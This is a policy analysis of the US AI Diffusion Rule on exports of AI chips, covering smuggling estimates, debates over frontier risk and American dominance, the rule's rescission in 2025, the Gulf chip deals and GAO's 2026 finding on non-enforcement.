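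Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives a less suspicious account, describing the rule as a compromise between controlling the most powerful AI systems, promoting American exports, and gaining leverage over other governments. Of these aims, only control might have much to do with frontier risk, and a government that only wanted to stay ahead would want it too. But a government set on dominance could more simply have refused to sell large numbers of chips even to allies, or sold as many as possible everywhere to make the world dependent on them. The US government gave up some control and some sales, so it must have been worried about something that unlimited exports would make worse.

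### Chips that leaked through third countries

Smuggling worried officials most. An official who accepted that Portugal was harmless could still want a limit there, because chips can be resold. There is good evidence that chips were being smuggled on a large scale, although the numbers are very uncertain.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024. In its model, shell companies bought small numbers of chips from resellers, while real cloud companies acting as fronts ordered large numbers from server makers and re-exported some of them. CNAS ran the model many times, using a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. The results were between 10,000 and several hundred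 thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000, nearly three times the standard country cap. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that sellers' claims were probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. Its researchers first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They scaled this up by assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, although they thought the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They also multiplied the likely number of sellers inside China by the amount each one traded. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The combined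 estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, was 660,000, which is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 13 times the cap BIS set for Portugal.

Prosecutors have since strengthened part of this evidence. The largest case on Epoch's list concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, admitted his part in a $2.5 billion scheme, while the company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a Californian company owner in a separate case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged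 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found a pattern of legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia, and false labels across five prosecutions.

A new indictment in the Super Micro case may mean that Epoch's list counts some servers twice. Epoch treated the second-largest entry, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, as separate from the buyer in the Super Micro case. But The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that on 8 December prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, of using his companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. If the cases overlap, the total for known cases is too high, and so is the part of Epoch's estimate based on it.

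Those two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the volume on the list, which helps the case of the rule's defenders. Press reports credited Megaspeed with importing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could locate only about 86,000. A company based in tier 2 could not have bought anything like that number through small orders or an ordinary licence. It would have needed validated status, which required inspections and twice-yearly reports. Inspections alone might not have been enough, since prosecutors say the Super Micro smugglers showed US inspectors fake replica servers after sending the real ones to China. The signal-timing test that BIS suggested would have been harder to fool, because a dummy server has no chip to respond to the signal.

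Smaller smugglers would have had an easier time because, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, someone who set up several shell companies could have used the small-order exemption for each of them. BIS counted subsidiaries together, but it would have had to find out who really owned the shells. Carnegie suggested cutting the exemption from 1,700 H100s to about 300. Enforcement was also short of money. CNAS estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

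Nearly all this evidence concerns Asia, yet Portugal faced the same cap. Carnegie replied that smugglers relocate. After the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling grew in Southeast Asia, and if Washington restricted sales there too, the trade might shift to India or Latin America. This is a good argument for a worldwide rule, but it does not settle which tier each country belongs in. Carnegie itself judged that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and the entire EU currently presented low risks and should join the favoured group.

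The United States could also have tracked chips without rationing them. CNAS recommended that sellers notify BIS of every export and resale of controlled chips, and that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Both measures would work in Portugal as well as in Malaysia, without limiting how many chips a Portuguese company could buy.

Smuggling is also less connected to frontier risk than to the American lead. By the calculation used earlier for the country cap, about 10,600 H100s in one cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in nine months. That is less than 2% of the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers had taken to China. Better enforcement would have left Chinese companies with fewer chips, but it would have had to be nearly perfect to stop them from training a model that BIS considered dangerous. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI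 policy in the Trump White House, made a similar point in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observed that even leading supporters of export controls tend to accept that China will be able to train frontier models. They hope to deny it the benefits of using AI throughout its economy, which takes far more chips. Ball thought this sensible, but concluded that if frontier AI is a kind of weapon, export controls are unlikely to keep it from an adversary.

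### Protecting the largest clusters

A data centre that trains frontier models also needs protection because spies could copy the weights or a government could seize the building. Carnegie took both dangers seriously, and they apply even in a friendly country to a poorly secured cluster. They are the best argument for the locks, guards and staff checks that BIS required of validated operators.

Frontier risk is a much weaker argument for limits on quantity. If a company's sites in India are secure, there is no obvious reason why the risk becomes unacceptable once they hold 7% of its computing power. Carnegie thought the 7% limit would have done little for national security, given the security standards and the separate 25% limit for tier 2 as a whole. Carnegie preferred to keep the 25% limit and let companies decide how to divide their chips among countries.

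Harithas thought BIS also meant the caps to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation and push the rest into a few places it could inspect, which explains why it was generous to validated operators. But a uniform cap would have put the most pressure on the largest countries, whether or not chips were leaking from them, and Carnegie recommended a higher limit for India.

### Who gained from the limits

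By early 2025, developers in several tier 2 countries were planning data centres that would need more chips than the caps allowed. Besides the projects in Malaysia, India and the Gulf, the CSIS analysis described a site in Indonesia that could grow to 500 MW, enough to power about 350,000 H100s, or seven times the standard cap. In Brazil, the company Scala proposed a 4,750 MW "AI City" next to an idle electricity substation. At that size it could have held more than 60 times the cap, but it would cost over $90 billion and may never grow that large.

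Harithas explained how American companies would benefit. Developers borrow much of the money for a data centre before it has customers, and they owe loan payments even if it isn't full. A Malaysian developer with a nearly finished site could not afford to wait while four US government departments reviewed its application for validated status. It would probably lease the building to an American cloud company that already had universal status and could install chips at once. Malaysian customers would then come to depend on that company's systems.

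The rule would also have moved investment to favoured countries. Australia had about 3,000 MW of data centre capacity planned and faced no cap on chip imports, and CSIS expected it to attract customers who could no longer expand in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group thought other governments might bring competition cases against the universal status system if they decided it favoured American incumbents.

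Supporters replied that the limits matched where data centres already were. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in tier 1, so an American company could meet the location limits without closing anything. But the caps were meant to affect future construction, and by 2027 they would have constrained the countries with the largest plans. Rhodium thought the limits were aimed mainly at two of these, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which had both announced plans to build infrastructure for frontier training. If so, BIS restricted more than a hundred other countries so that it could restrict these two without naming them.

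Other critics thought the rule would weaken American influence by driving customers to China. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, published by From the New World, warned that it could surrender the developing world's AI infrastructure to Chinese companies, which could expand there freely and lower their costs. That risk depended on whether China had chips to sell.

China had very few AI chips to sell abroad. According to CSIS, Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip at the time. Of the 263 models for which Epoch AI knew the hardware, only two had used Ascend chips. Huawei relied on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make the chips. The usable share had reportedly risen from 20% to 40% in a year, but more than half were still defective. Rhodium found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, particularly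 in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none yet had the hardware for AI.

Estimates of Huawei's output differed widely. CSIS cited a forecast that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI chips in American companies' US data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports stricter controls, put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips a year. It also cited an estimate that Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million a year of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls. On either output estimate, Huawei would have had little left to export after supplying Chinese customers.

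This weakens the fear that tier 2 countries would quickly turn to China, at least for chips. It also strengthens the complaint about dominance, because a customer with no other supplier must accept the seller's conditions. Harithas doubted this dependence would last. He expected richer tier 2 countries to develop modest chips of their own, perhaps using RISC-V, a free and open design standard, though he admitted most such projects were at an early stage.

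### What DeepSeek's model showed

On 20 January 2025, a week after the government announced the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download its weights. R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, at roughly 4% of the price. Many people concluded that limits on chips had become pointless.

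Rhodium disagreed. DeepSeek had found ways to get more out of each chip, but developers with more chips could use the same methods to build still better models. Cheaper reasoning would also increase demand for chips, since reasoning models do more calculation for every answer. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, including the H800, which American companies could sell to China until October 2023. The company acknowledged that the export controls were a serious obstacle. Its app reached the top of the download charts in late January and then stalled, partly because it lacked the chips to serve so many new users.

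R1 did more damage to the frontier-risk argument. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, says that V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each piece of data and that training used 14.8 trillion pieces. By the BIS formula, this comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold for the control on weights. DeepSeek did it in under two months with 2,048 H800s. A tier 2 company could have bought 1,700 H100s in a year without a licence, and at the rate assumed earlier for the country cap, these would have completed the same training run in 56 days. (This leaves out failed experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1.)

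A start-up in Warsaw or Jakarta with enough expertise could therefore have trained such a model without asking BIS for anything, though it would have had little reason to, because it could download R1. If models at that level had been dangerous, the tiers would not have contained them. The tiers would still have helped preserve a lead, since companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could apply DeepSeek's methods on a much larger scale.

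In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) questioned the assumption behind chip limits that developers improve their models mainly by using more computation in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If progress came to depend on better algorithms or data instead, he argued, the limits would do nothing except alienate other countries. He also recognised that reasoning models might move the demand for computation to a later stage, in which case companies with the most chips would keep their advantage. Training computation has continued to grow, and reasoning models have added to the demand, so his objection looks weaker than it did in early 2025. The spread of efficient methods to small developers is still a problem for the limits.

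### What the companies wanted

On the day the rule was announced, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called it an overreach that officials had disguised as a measure against China, and said it would do nothing for American security. Nvidia had an interest in selling to every country. The caps might have cost it little in the short term, because chips were scarce and it could have sold them to other buyers. It had more to lose in the long term, because its largest customers were American cloud companies, and Google and Amazon were designing their own AI chips, so it needed customers elsewhere.

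Oracle's objections were also commercial, but more specific. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, published three posts on the subject between December 2024 and February 2025, and the company wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its technology. Oracle's plans in Malaysia were likely to exceed the 7% limit. It would have reached that limit with a much smaller data centre than Microsoft could have built there, so the same limit would have given the larger company an advantage.

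Microsoft first said it could comply with the rule. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits for tier 2 countries and keep the security standards. His proposal was close to what an official concerned only with theft would want. It would also have suited Microsoft, which was building data centres in several tier 2 countries and could meet the standards more easily than a new local competitor.

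In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel listed the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, among the critics who thought the tiers were unrealistic and unenforceable.

Anthropic, by contrast, called the rule essential to winning the competition with China in its comment to the government, and asked the administration to preserve and strengthen it. Its proposed changes included a lower limit for small orders, more money for enforcement, and a way for tier 2 countries with secure data centres to obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* cited smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also warned against repeating the history of chip manufacturing, in which the American share of world production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. It said the caps would ensure that American companies built the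 coming AI infrastructure in America.

Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to AI safety, so it is striking that it relied on the US lead to make its case. It may have chosen arguments that would appeal to the Trump administration, which had little interest in safety regulation. Rhodium noted that Anthropic and OpenAI also had an apparent business interest in restricting challengers abroad, because they had spent billions of dollars on closed models and were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The caps would have restricted such challengers without affecting Anthropic's sales of access to its own models over the internet. None of this makes its evidence on smuggling wrong, and independent researchers have reached similar conclusions.

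These disagreements complicate the claim that the rule protected American companies. It protected American cloud companies and model developers from foreign competitors, but limited the market for American chips. The claim that it protected American leverage is easier to defend. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, thought the rule was clearly meant to use access to AI to build alliances and shut China out of other countries' markets.

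### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Many supporters of the rule would have rejected the choice between dominance and safety. Anthropic told the government that extremely powerful AI would arrive within a few years and that America had to keep control of it. On this view, a developer whose closest rival is a month behind will be tempted to release a model that fails its safety tests, while one with a longer lead can delay it. Keeping a country ahead is therefore a safety measure if that country can be trusted to be careful. The October 2024 memorandum made a version of this argument. If the argument is right, many provisions that seem aimed at dominance could also serve safety.

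For this to work, the lead has to be long enough to use. American officials put it at 6 to 18 months in January 2025, and DeepSeek then matched o1 after four months. In July 2025 Leicht judged that the leading open models, such as DeepSeek's, were about half a year behind. Six months is enough to test a model thoroughly and fix some problems, but may not be enough to solve a hard research problem such as making a highly capable system reliably obey its operators. A developer that used the whole six months would also have no lead left for the next model.

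The United States' lead over China is also longer than any American company's lead over the others. If Google delayed a model for three months, it would still be ahead of its Chinese competitors but might lose customers to OpenAI. American developers could use the country's lead to delay models only if they acted together, by agreement or because the government required it.

Capping tier 2 countries would have done little to lengthen American developers' lead over their closest competitors, because no company in a country like Poland or Portugal was near enough to the frontier to make them hurry. The caps could have helped against China by reducing chip smuggling. They could also have kept the Gulf states, which had the money and electricity for very large clusters, out of the race to build frontier AI. With fewer governments and companies at the frontier, an agreement to slow down would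 be easier to reach. This is probably the best safety argument for capping countries that were neither hostile nor careless, and it could justify limits on very large clusters anywhere. But it doesn't explain why France, which had serious AI developers, faced no cap.

The lead would also have to be used for safety, which the rule did not require. Leicht pointed out that American policymakers disagreed on what winning meant. Some expected AI to decide a war and wanted to reach the most powerful systems first and guard them, while others saw it as an economic resource and wanted to sell as much of it as possible. Neither group had much reason to leave a finished model unused for six months. CNAS (2025) recommended keeping caps in a revised rule, partly to preserve America's advantage in computing power and prevent competitors from overtaking it.

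A supporter could reply that a lead is valuable even if nobody has promised to use it well. If tests revealed a serious danger, a government with a year's lead could order a delay, while one with no lead would be afraid to. This is true, and a better argument than the claim that leadership produces safety by itself. But the option to delay would be of little use if each government believed it could not let its lead shrink.

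The effect on rivals is harder to judge. Ball thought the 2022 controls appeared to have made China redouble its efforts to build an advanced chip industry. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, countered that Xi Jinping's push for technological self-reliance predated the chip controls. This shows that China would have tried anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard, since Chinese companies able to buy Nvidia's chips would have had less reason to buy inferior ones from Huawei and fund their improvement. According to Rhodium, US policymakers had largely stopped disputing that the controls spurred China's efforts and accepted this as a drawback.

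Whether the controls' benefits outweighed their drawbacks depends on timing. Export controls slow China down at once, while a new chip industry takes many years to build. If the most dangerous developments come within two or three years, the United States benefits when it matters, before China can catch up. If they come in fifteen years, the controls may have helped to create a competitor that no longer needs American chips. Harithas accepted that someone who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) within two or three years might reasonably think it worth alienating tier 2. He thought the same policy would be self-defeating for a government that wanted long-term control of the world's AI infrastructure.

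RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes the idea that AI competition has a finish line. It describes the competition as a marathon in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies over many years. If so, there would be no single moment when a six-month lead determined how safe the technology was.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare in 2026, argued that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. If they are right about domestic regulation, the government could have started by requiring the leading American developers to test their models, without first restricting exports to Poland or India.

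## The withdrawal of the rule and the Gulf chip deals

The Trump administration lifted the limits on Poland and India in May 2025 without asking American developers to test anything. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation, and that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), the Commerce Department was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other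 countries.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement officials to ignore the rule. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS ended its press release by saying the day's actions would "maintain global AI dominance".

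In this announcement, BIS neither disputed nor accepted the frontier-risk reason. It did not mention weapons, terrorists or accidents, nor did it argue that the preamble exaggerated these dangers or that the caps were too loose to prevent them. It promised a replacement rule "in the future" but did not otherwise explain what would protect the weights of the largest models once the control on them lapsed. Officials may have had views on the danger that they left out of a short press release. But the Biden White House had at least listed the dangers after its call for American leadership, and BIS now gave leadership and the exclusion of adversaries as its only aims.

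The two administrations disagreed less about the goal than about how to reach it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* points out that both clearly wanted to win a race for AI supremacy, and that Biden's officials had mostly "play[ed] defense" with regulation. Trump's officials wanted to win by selling chips abroad.

### Who wanted the rule withdrawn

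In April 2025, a group of Republican senators asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in a letter to withdraw the rule because it would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia, which had attacked the rule since January, praised the decision to withdraw it, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, was the most prominent advocate of the new policy. He told an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology, and that the government should never have applied such restrictions to friendly countries. He wanted most of the world to build on American chips and models. The Biden White House had wanted much the same, for the world's AI to run on "American rails", but Sacks thought that rationing the chips would defeat the purpose.

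The administration made the same case in general terms, warning that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, since Huawei could barely supply its customers in China.

Sacks also thought that people worried too much about smuggling. He argued that a rack of advanced servers is about eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count the racks. The Super Micro case has since weakened this argument, because prosecutors say that the smugglers showed inspectors replicas. Counting racks also doesn't detect Chinese customers who use the servers over the internet, which had worried Estevez most in the Middle East.

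### The guidance on China

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. They covered Chinese chips, diversion, and the training of AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export controls, concluded that the administration was taking "narrower aim at China's access".

The document on Chinese chips relied on General Prohibition 10, a provision of US export law that forbids people to buy, use or service an item when they know that someone broke the law in making or shipping it. BIS thought Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been designed with American software or made with American tools, without the necessary licence. A Malaysian company that installed them could therefore break US law even if it dealt with no Americans. BIS at first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere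 in the world was a violation, then softened this to a warning about the risks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* explained that the possible penalties included fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges.

This guidance served the US lead most directly. On the same day that the administration stopped rationing American chips, it warned foreign buyers against using the main alternative, Huawei's Ascend chips. The warning is hard to justify on safety grounds, because an Ascend chip is considerably slower than an H100 and no more dangerous in the same hands.

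In the diversion document, BIS advised American companies on how to protect their supply chains from smugglers. Sellers would have to spot suspicious customers themselves, and no cap would limit the damage if they failed.

The policy statement on training models comes closest to the frontier-risk reason. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the statement relied on existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for certain purposes, including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS warned that these controls could apply to chips and computing power used to train models for companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS therefore accepted that a model could help someone make such weapons, but acted on this only where a rival state was involved.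 Its argument no longer included the preamble's example of a novice with a chemistry model, who might live anywhere.

### What the Gulf states were promised

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that same week and announced chip agreements during the trip. The main Saudi buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just created. It would receive 18,000 Nvidia chips for a 500 MW data centre, according to Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States*. The UAE would be able to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

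Many of the Emirati chips would go to a planned 5,000 MW site in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. By the conversion used earlier for data-centre plans, a site of that size could hold about 3.6 million H100s, or 71 times the standard country cap. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would run much of the computing there. PubAffairs Bruxelles describes an agreement between G42 and OpenAI on one part of the campus, the 1,000 MW "Stargate UAE". According to press reports, G42 would receive about a fifth of the chips each year and American companies the rest.

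The table assumes that all the chips were GB300s, Nvidia's newest model that year, with a TPP of about 60,000 each. It includes the first large authorisation for Gulf companies, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2025.

| | GB300s | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with the standard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order | 18,000 | 68,000 | 1.4 times |
| Authorisation of November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 | 2.7 times |
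| The UAE's planned imports in one year | 500,000 | 1.9 million | 38 times |

These equivalents exaggerate the chips' value for training, because the GB300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for most training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

The rule would have allowed the Saudi order if Humain had obtained validated status, but it would not have allowed the Emirati plan. G42's one-fifth share alone would be about 380,000 H100s in one year, more than the 320,000 that a national validated operator could have held in total by 2027. The American companies' share would be about 1.5 million a year. They would have needed a combined total of nearly 22 million chips worldwide to put that many in a single tier 2 country without exceeding the 7% limit.

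In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American infrastructure too, a matching provision mentioned in Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*. According to the White House, the Emiratis would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This resembles the Biden rule's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the US, since both aim at one chip in the US for every chip abroad, but under the UAE deal a foreign government would pay for the US data centres.

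Some opponents in Congress also argued that the deals would weaken the American lead in AI. CEPA quotes Senate Democrats who complained that the deals would deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here". Other critics objected that the Gulf governments disregarded democratic values and were deepening their military and technological ties with Russia and China.

The security terms are hard to assess. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to prevent diversion. But much about the deals was unknown when they were announced, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration itself might not have settled some crucial terms.

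*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the deals as building on earlier diplomacy, including the Biden administration's support for Microsoft's partnership with G42. CEPA says this partnership inspired the Diffusion Rule. If so, Biden's officials tried to turn one Gulf deal into a global system, and Trump's officials returned to negotiating individual deals.

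### Licences after the announcements

The announcements did not remove the need for licences, because BIS continued to enforce its October 2023 requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

American companies received approval first. Microsoft said that in September 2025 the Commerce Department had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 19,000 H100s, to the UAE. On 19 November the department authorised sales to G42 and Humain. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, reported that both companies could buy up to 35,000 GB300s. The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements.

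If the limit was 35,000 chips for each company, as the wording suggests, it was less of a break with the Biden rule than the May announcements were. The rule would have allowed a national validated operator the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. G42 received permission for the equivalent of about 133,000, six months after the president's visit. Even so, 35,000 GB300s in one cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, at the utilisation assumed earlier.

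Permission to buy also did not guarantee delivery. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reported that exports to the UAE had stalled by the summer of 2026 and that Iranian attacks had hampered construction. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran in February.

BIS then changed the UAE's legal status through a rule announced on 10 July 2026 and published four days later. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer needed licences for advanced AI chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, named G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that benefited. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, noted that the change also covered technology for oil and gas production, and Freifeld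 mentioned military equipment and spacecraft.

Anadolu Agency's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor* reported that BIS had moved the UAE from two restricted groups to the trusted Country Group A:5. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, described the UAE as the first Arab country with that status. Poland was in the same group but still faced a cap under the Diffusion Rule.

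According to Freifeld, the Commerce Department's reasons were decades of cooperation against Iran and its proxies, the UAE's "key role" in the recent strikes, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Being a wartime ally does not necessarily make the UAE good at preventing chip smuggling. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both had a presence there in 2025, and a source had told Reuters that smugglers were moving chips from the UAE to China.

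The July rule did nothing for Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depended on licences.

BIS caused particular trouble by promising in the rule to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. According to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks. The investment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but the administration could have dispelled that suspicion more easily if it had chosen companies by a published test.

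### Bargains compared with tiers

A week before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment had expected officials to struggle to negotiate separate deals if these replaced the tiers. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker the agreement between Microsoft and G42, and had never reached a broader one with the Emirati government. The State and Commerce departments did not have the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once. Carnegie feared that the government would either give away valuable technology for minor concessions or create a backlog that stopped exports "by accident rather than design".

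The worst of this did not happen, mainly because most countries did not have to negotiate. Carnegie was imagining a worldwide licence requirement, enforced until each country made an offer. Once BIS stopped enforcing its existing requirement, a Polish company could buy chips without Washington's approval. The bargaining was concentrated in the Gulf, where Carnegie's concern about delays looks justified.

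Published tiers help a company plan a data centre because they set out its limits in advance. In January 2025, G42 could have read its maximum for the end of 2026 in the Federal Register. Under the deals, it heard of a very large figure in May, received permission for a much smaller number in November, saw exports stall, and then became exempt from licensing. But the rule was less predictable than it seemed, because validated status could depend on an arrangement between governments that Biden's officials had already failed to secure with the UAE, and the next administration abandoned the three-year schedule after four months.

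Private negotiations can produce stricter security conditions than a general rule, because officials can tailor them to one country. Carnegie wanted Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, a demand that would make no sense for Iceland. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States obtained anything comparable. The Biden rule's detailed conditions were public, so other governments could copy or criticise them. The published terms of the Gulf agreements do not settle whether they contain anything like the rule's ban on training the largest models without permission, a question that matters a great deal to anyone worried about frontier risk.

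Bargaining's greatest strength should be leverage. The Biden rule offered governments a doubled cap but, as Carnegie pointed out, no explicit way to move up to tier 1, which was the most attractive reward. Trump's negotiators could offer almost anything. Carnegie warned that they might use this advantage badly, for example by trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans.

Leber and colleagues found it unclear what the United States had received for the July 2026 exemption. The UAE had announced its $1.4 trillion investment plan in March 2025, before the chip agreement, and had already helped against Iran. Washington may have extracted other promises in private. It can also threaten to revoke the exemption, but that would mean a public quarrel with an ally, which it could avoid by quietly delaying a licence. An official who cared mainly about leverage would have had reason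 to keep the licences.

### The rule's legal status until November 2026

BIS could not repeal the rule with a press release. A US regulation stays in the official compilation, the Code of Federal Regulations, until the agency publishes another rule that removes it. BIS seems to have been unsure how to describe what it had done. It wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission in the version of the press release dated 12 May, and that it had "announced" one in the web version of 13 May.

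The worldwide licence requirement therefore remained law. A seller who shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025 legally needed a licence, but would not be punished for lacking one while the non-enforcement policy lasted. The country cap was also still in the Code when the Commerce Department authorised chips for G42 that totalled more than twice the cap.

BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In an earlier agenda, the government had described the rule as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined framework.

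Senator Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. The question mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it. If a resolution of disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force.

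The Commerce Department replied that the press release was only the first step towards a new regulation and merely described how the department would use its enforcement discretion. On 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not final, because the department had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final, because officials had already given the order, it applied to everyone the rule covered, and it was not a draft open for comment.

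The law exempts internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders, so GAO also had to decide whether the non-enforcement policy qualified. It compared the policy with a temporary one that delayed penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, so their obligations had not changed. By contrast, the Commerce Department was acting as if the Diffusion Rule no longer existed, which suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties. The department had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

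GAO concluded that the department should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. The conclusion did not bring the tiers back, because GAO advises Congress and cannot order an agency to enforce anything. A resolution of disapproval would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Pillsbury, a law firm, thought the decision left companies to weigh the risks of compliance for themselves.

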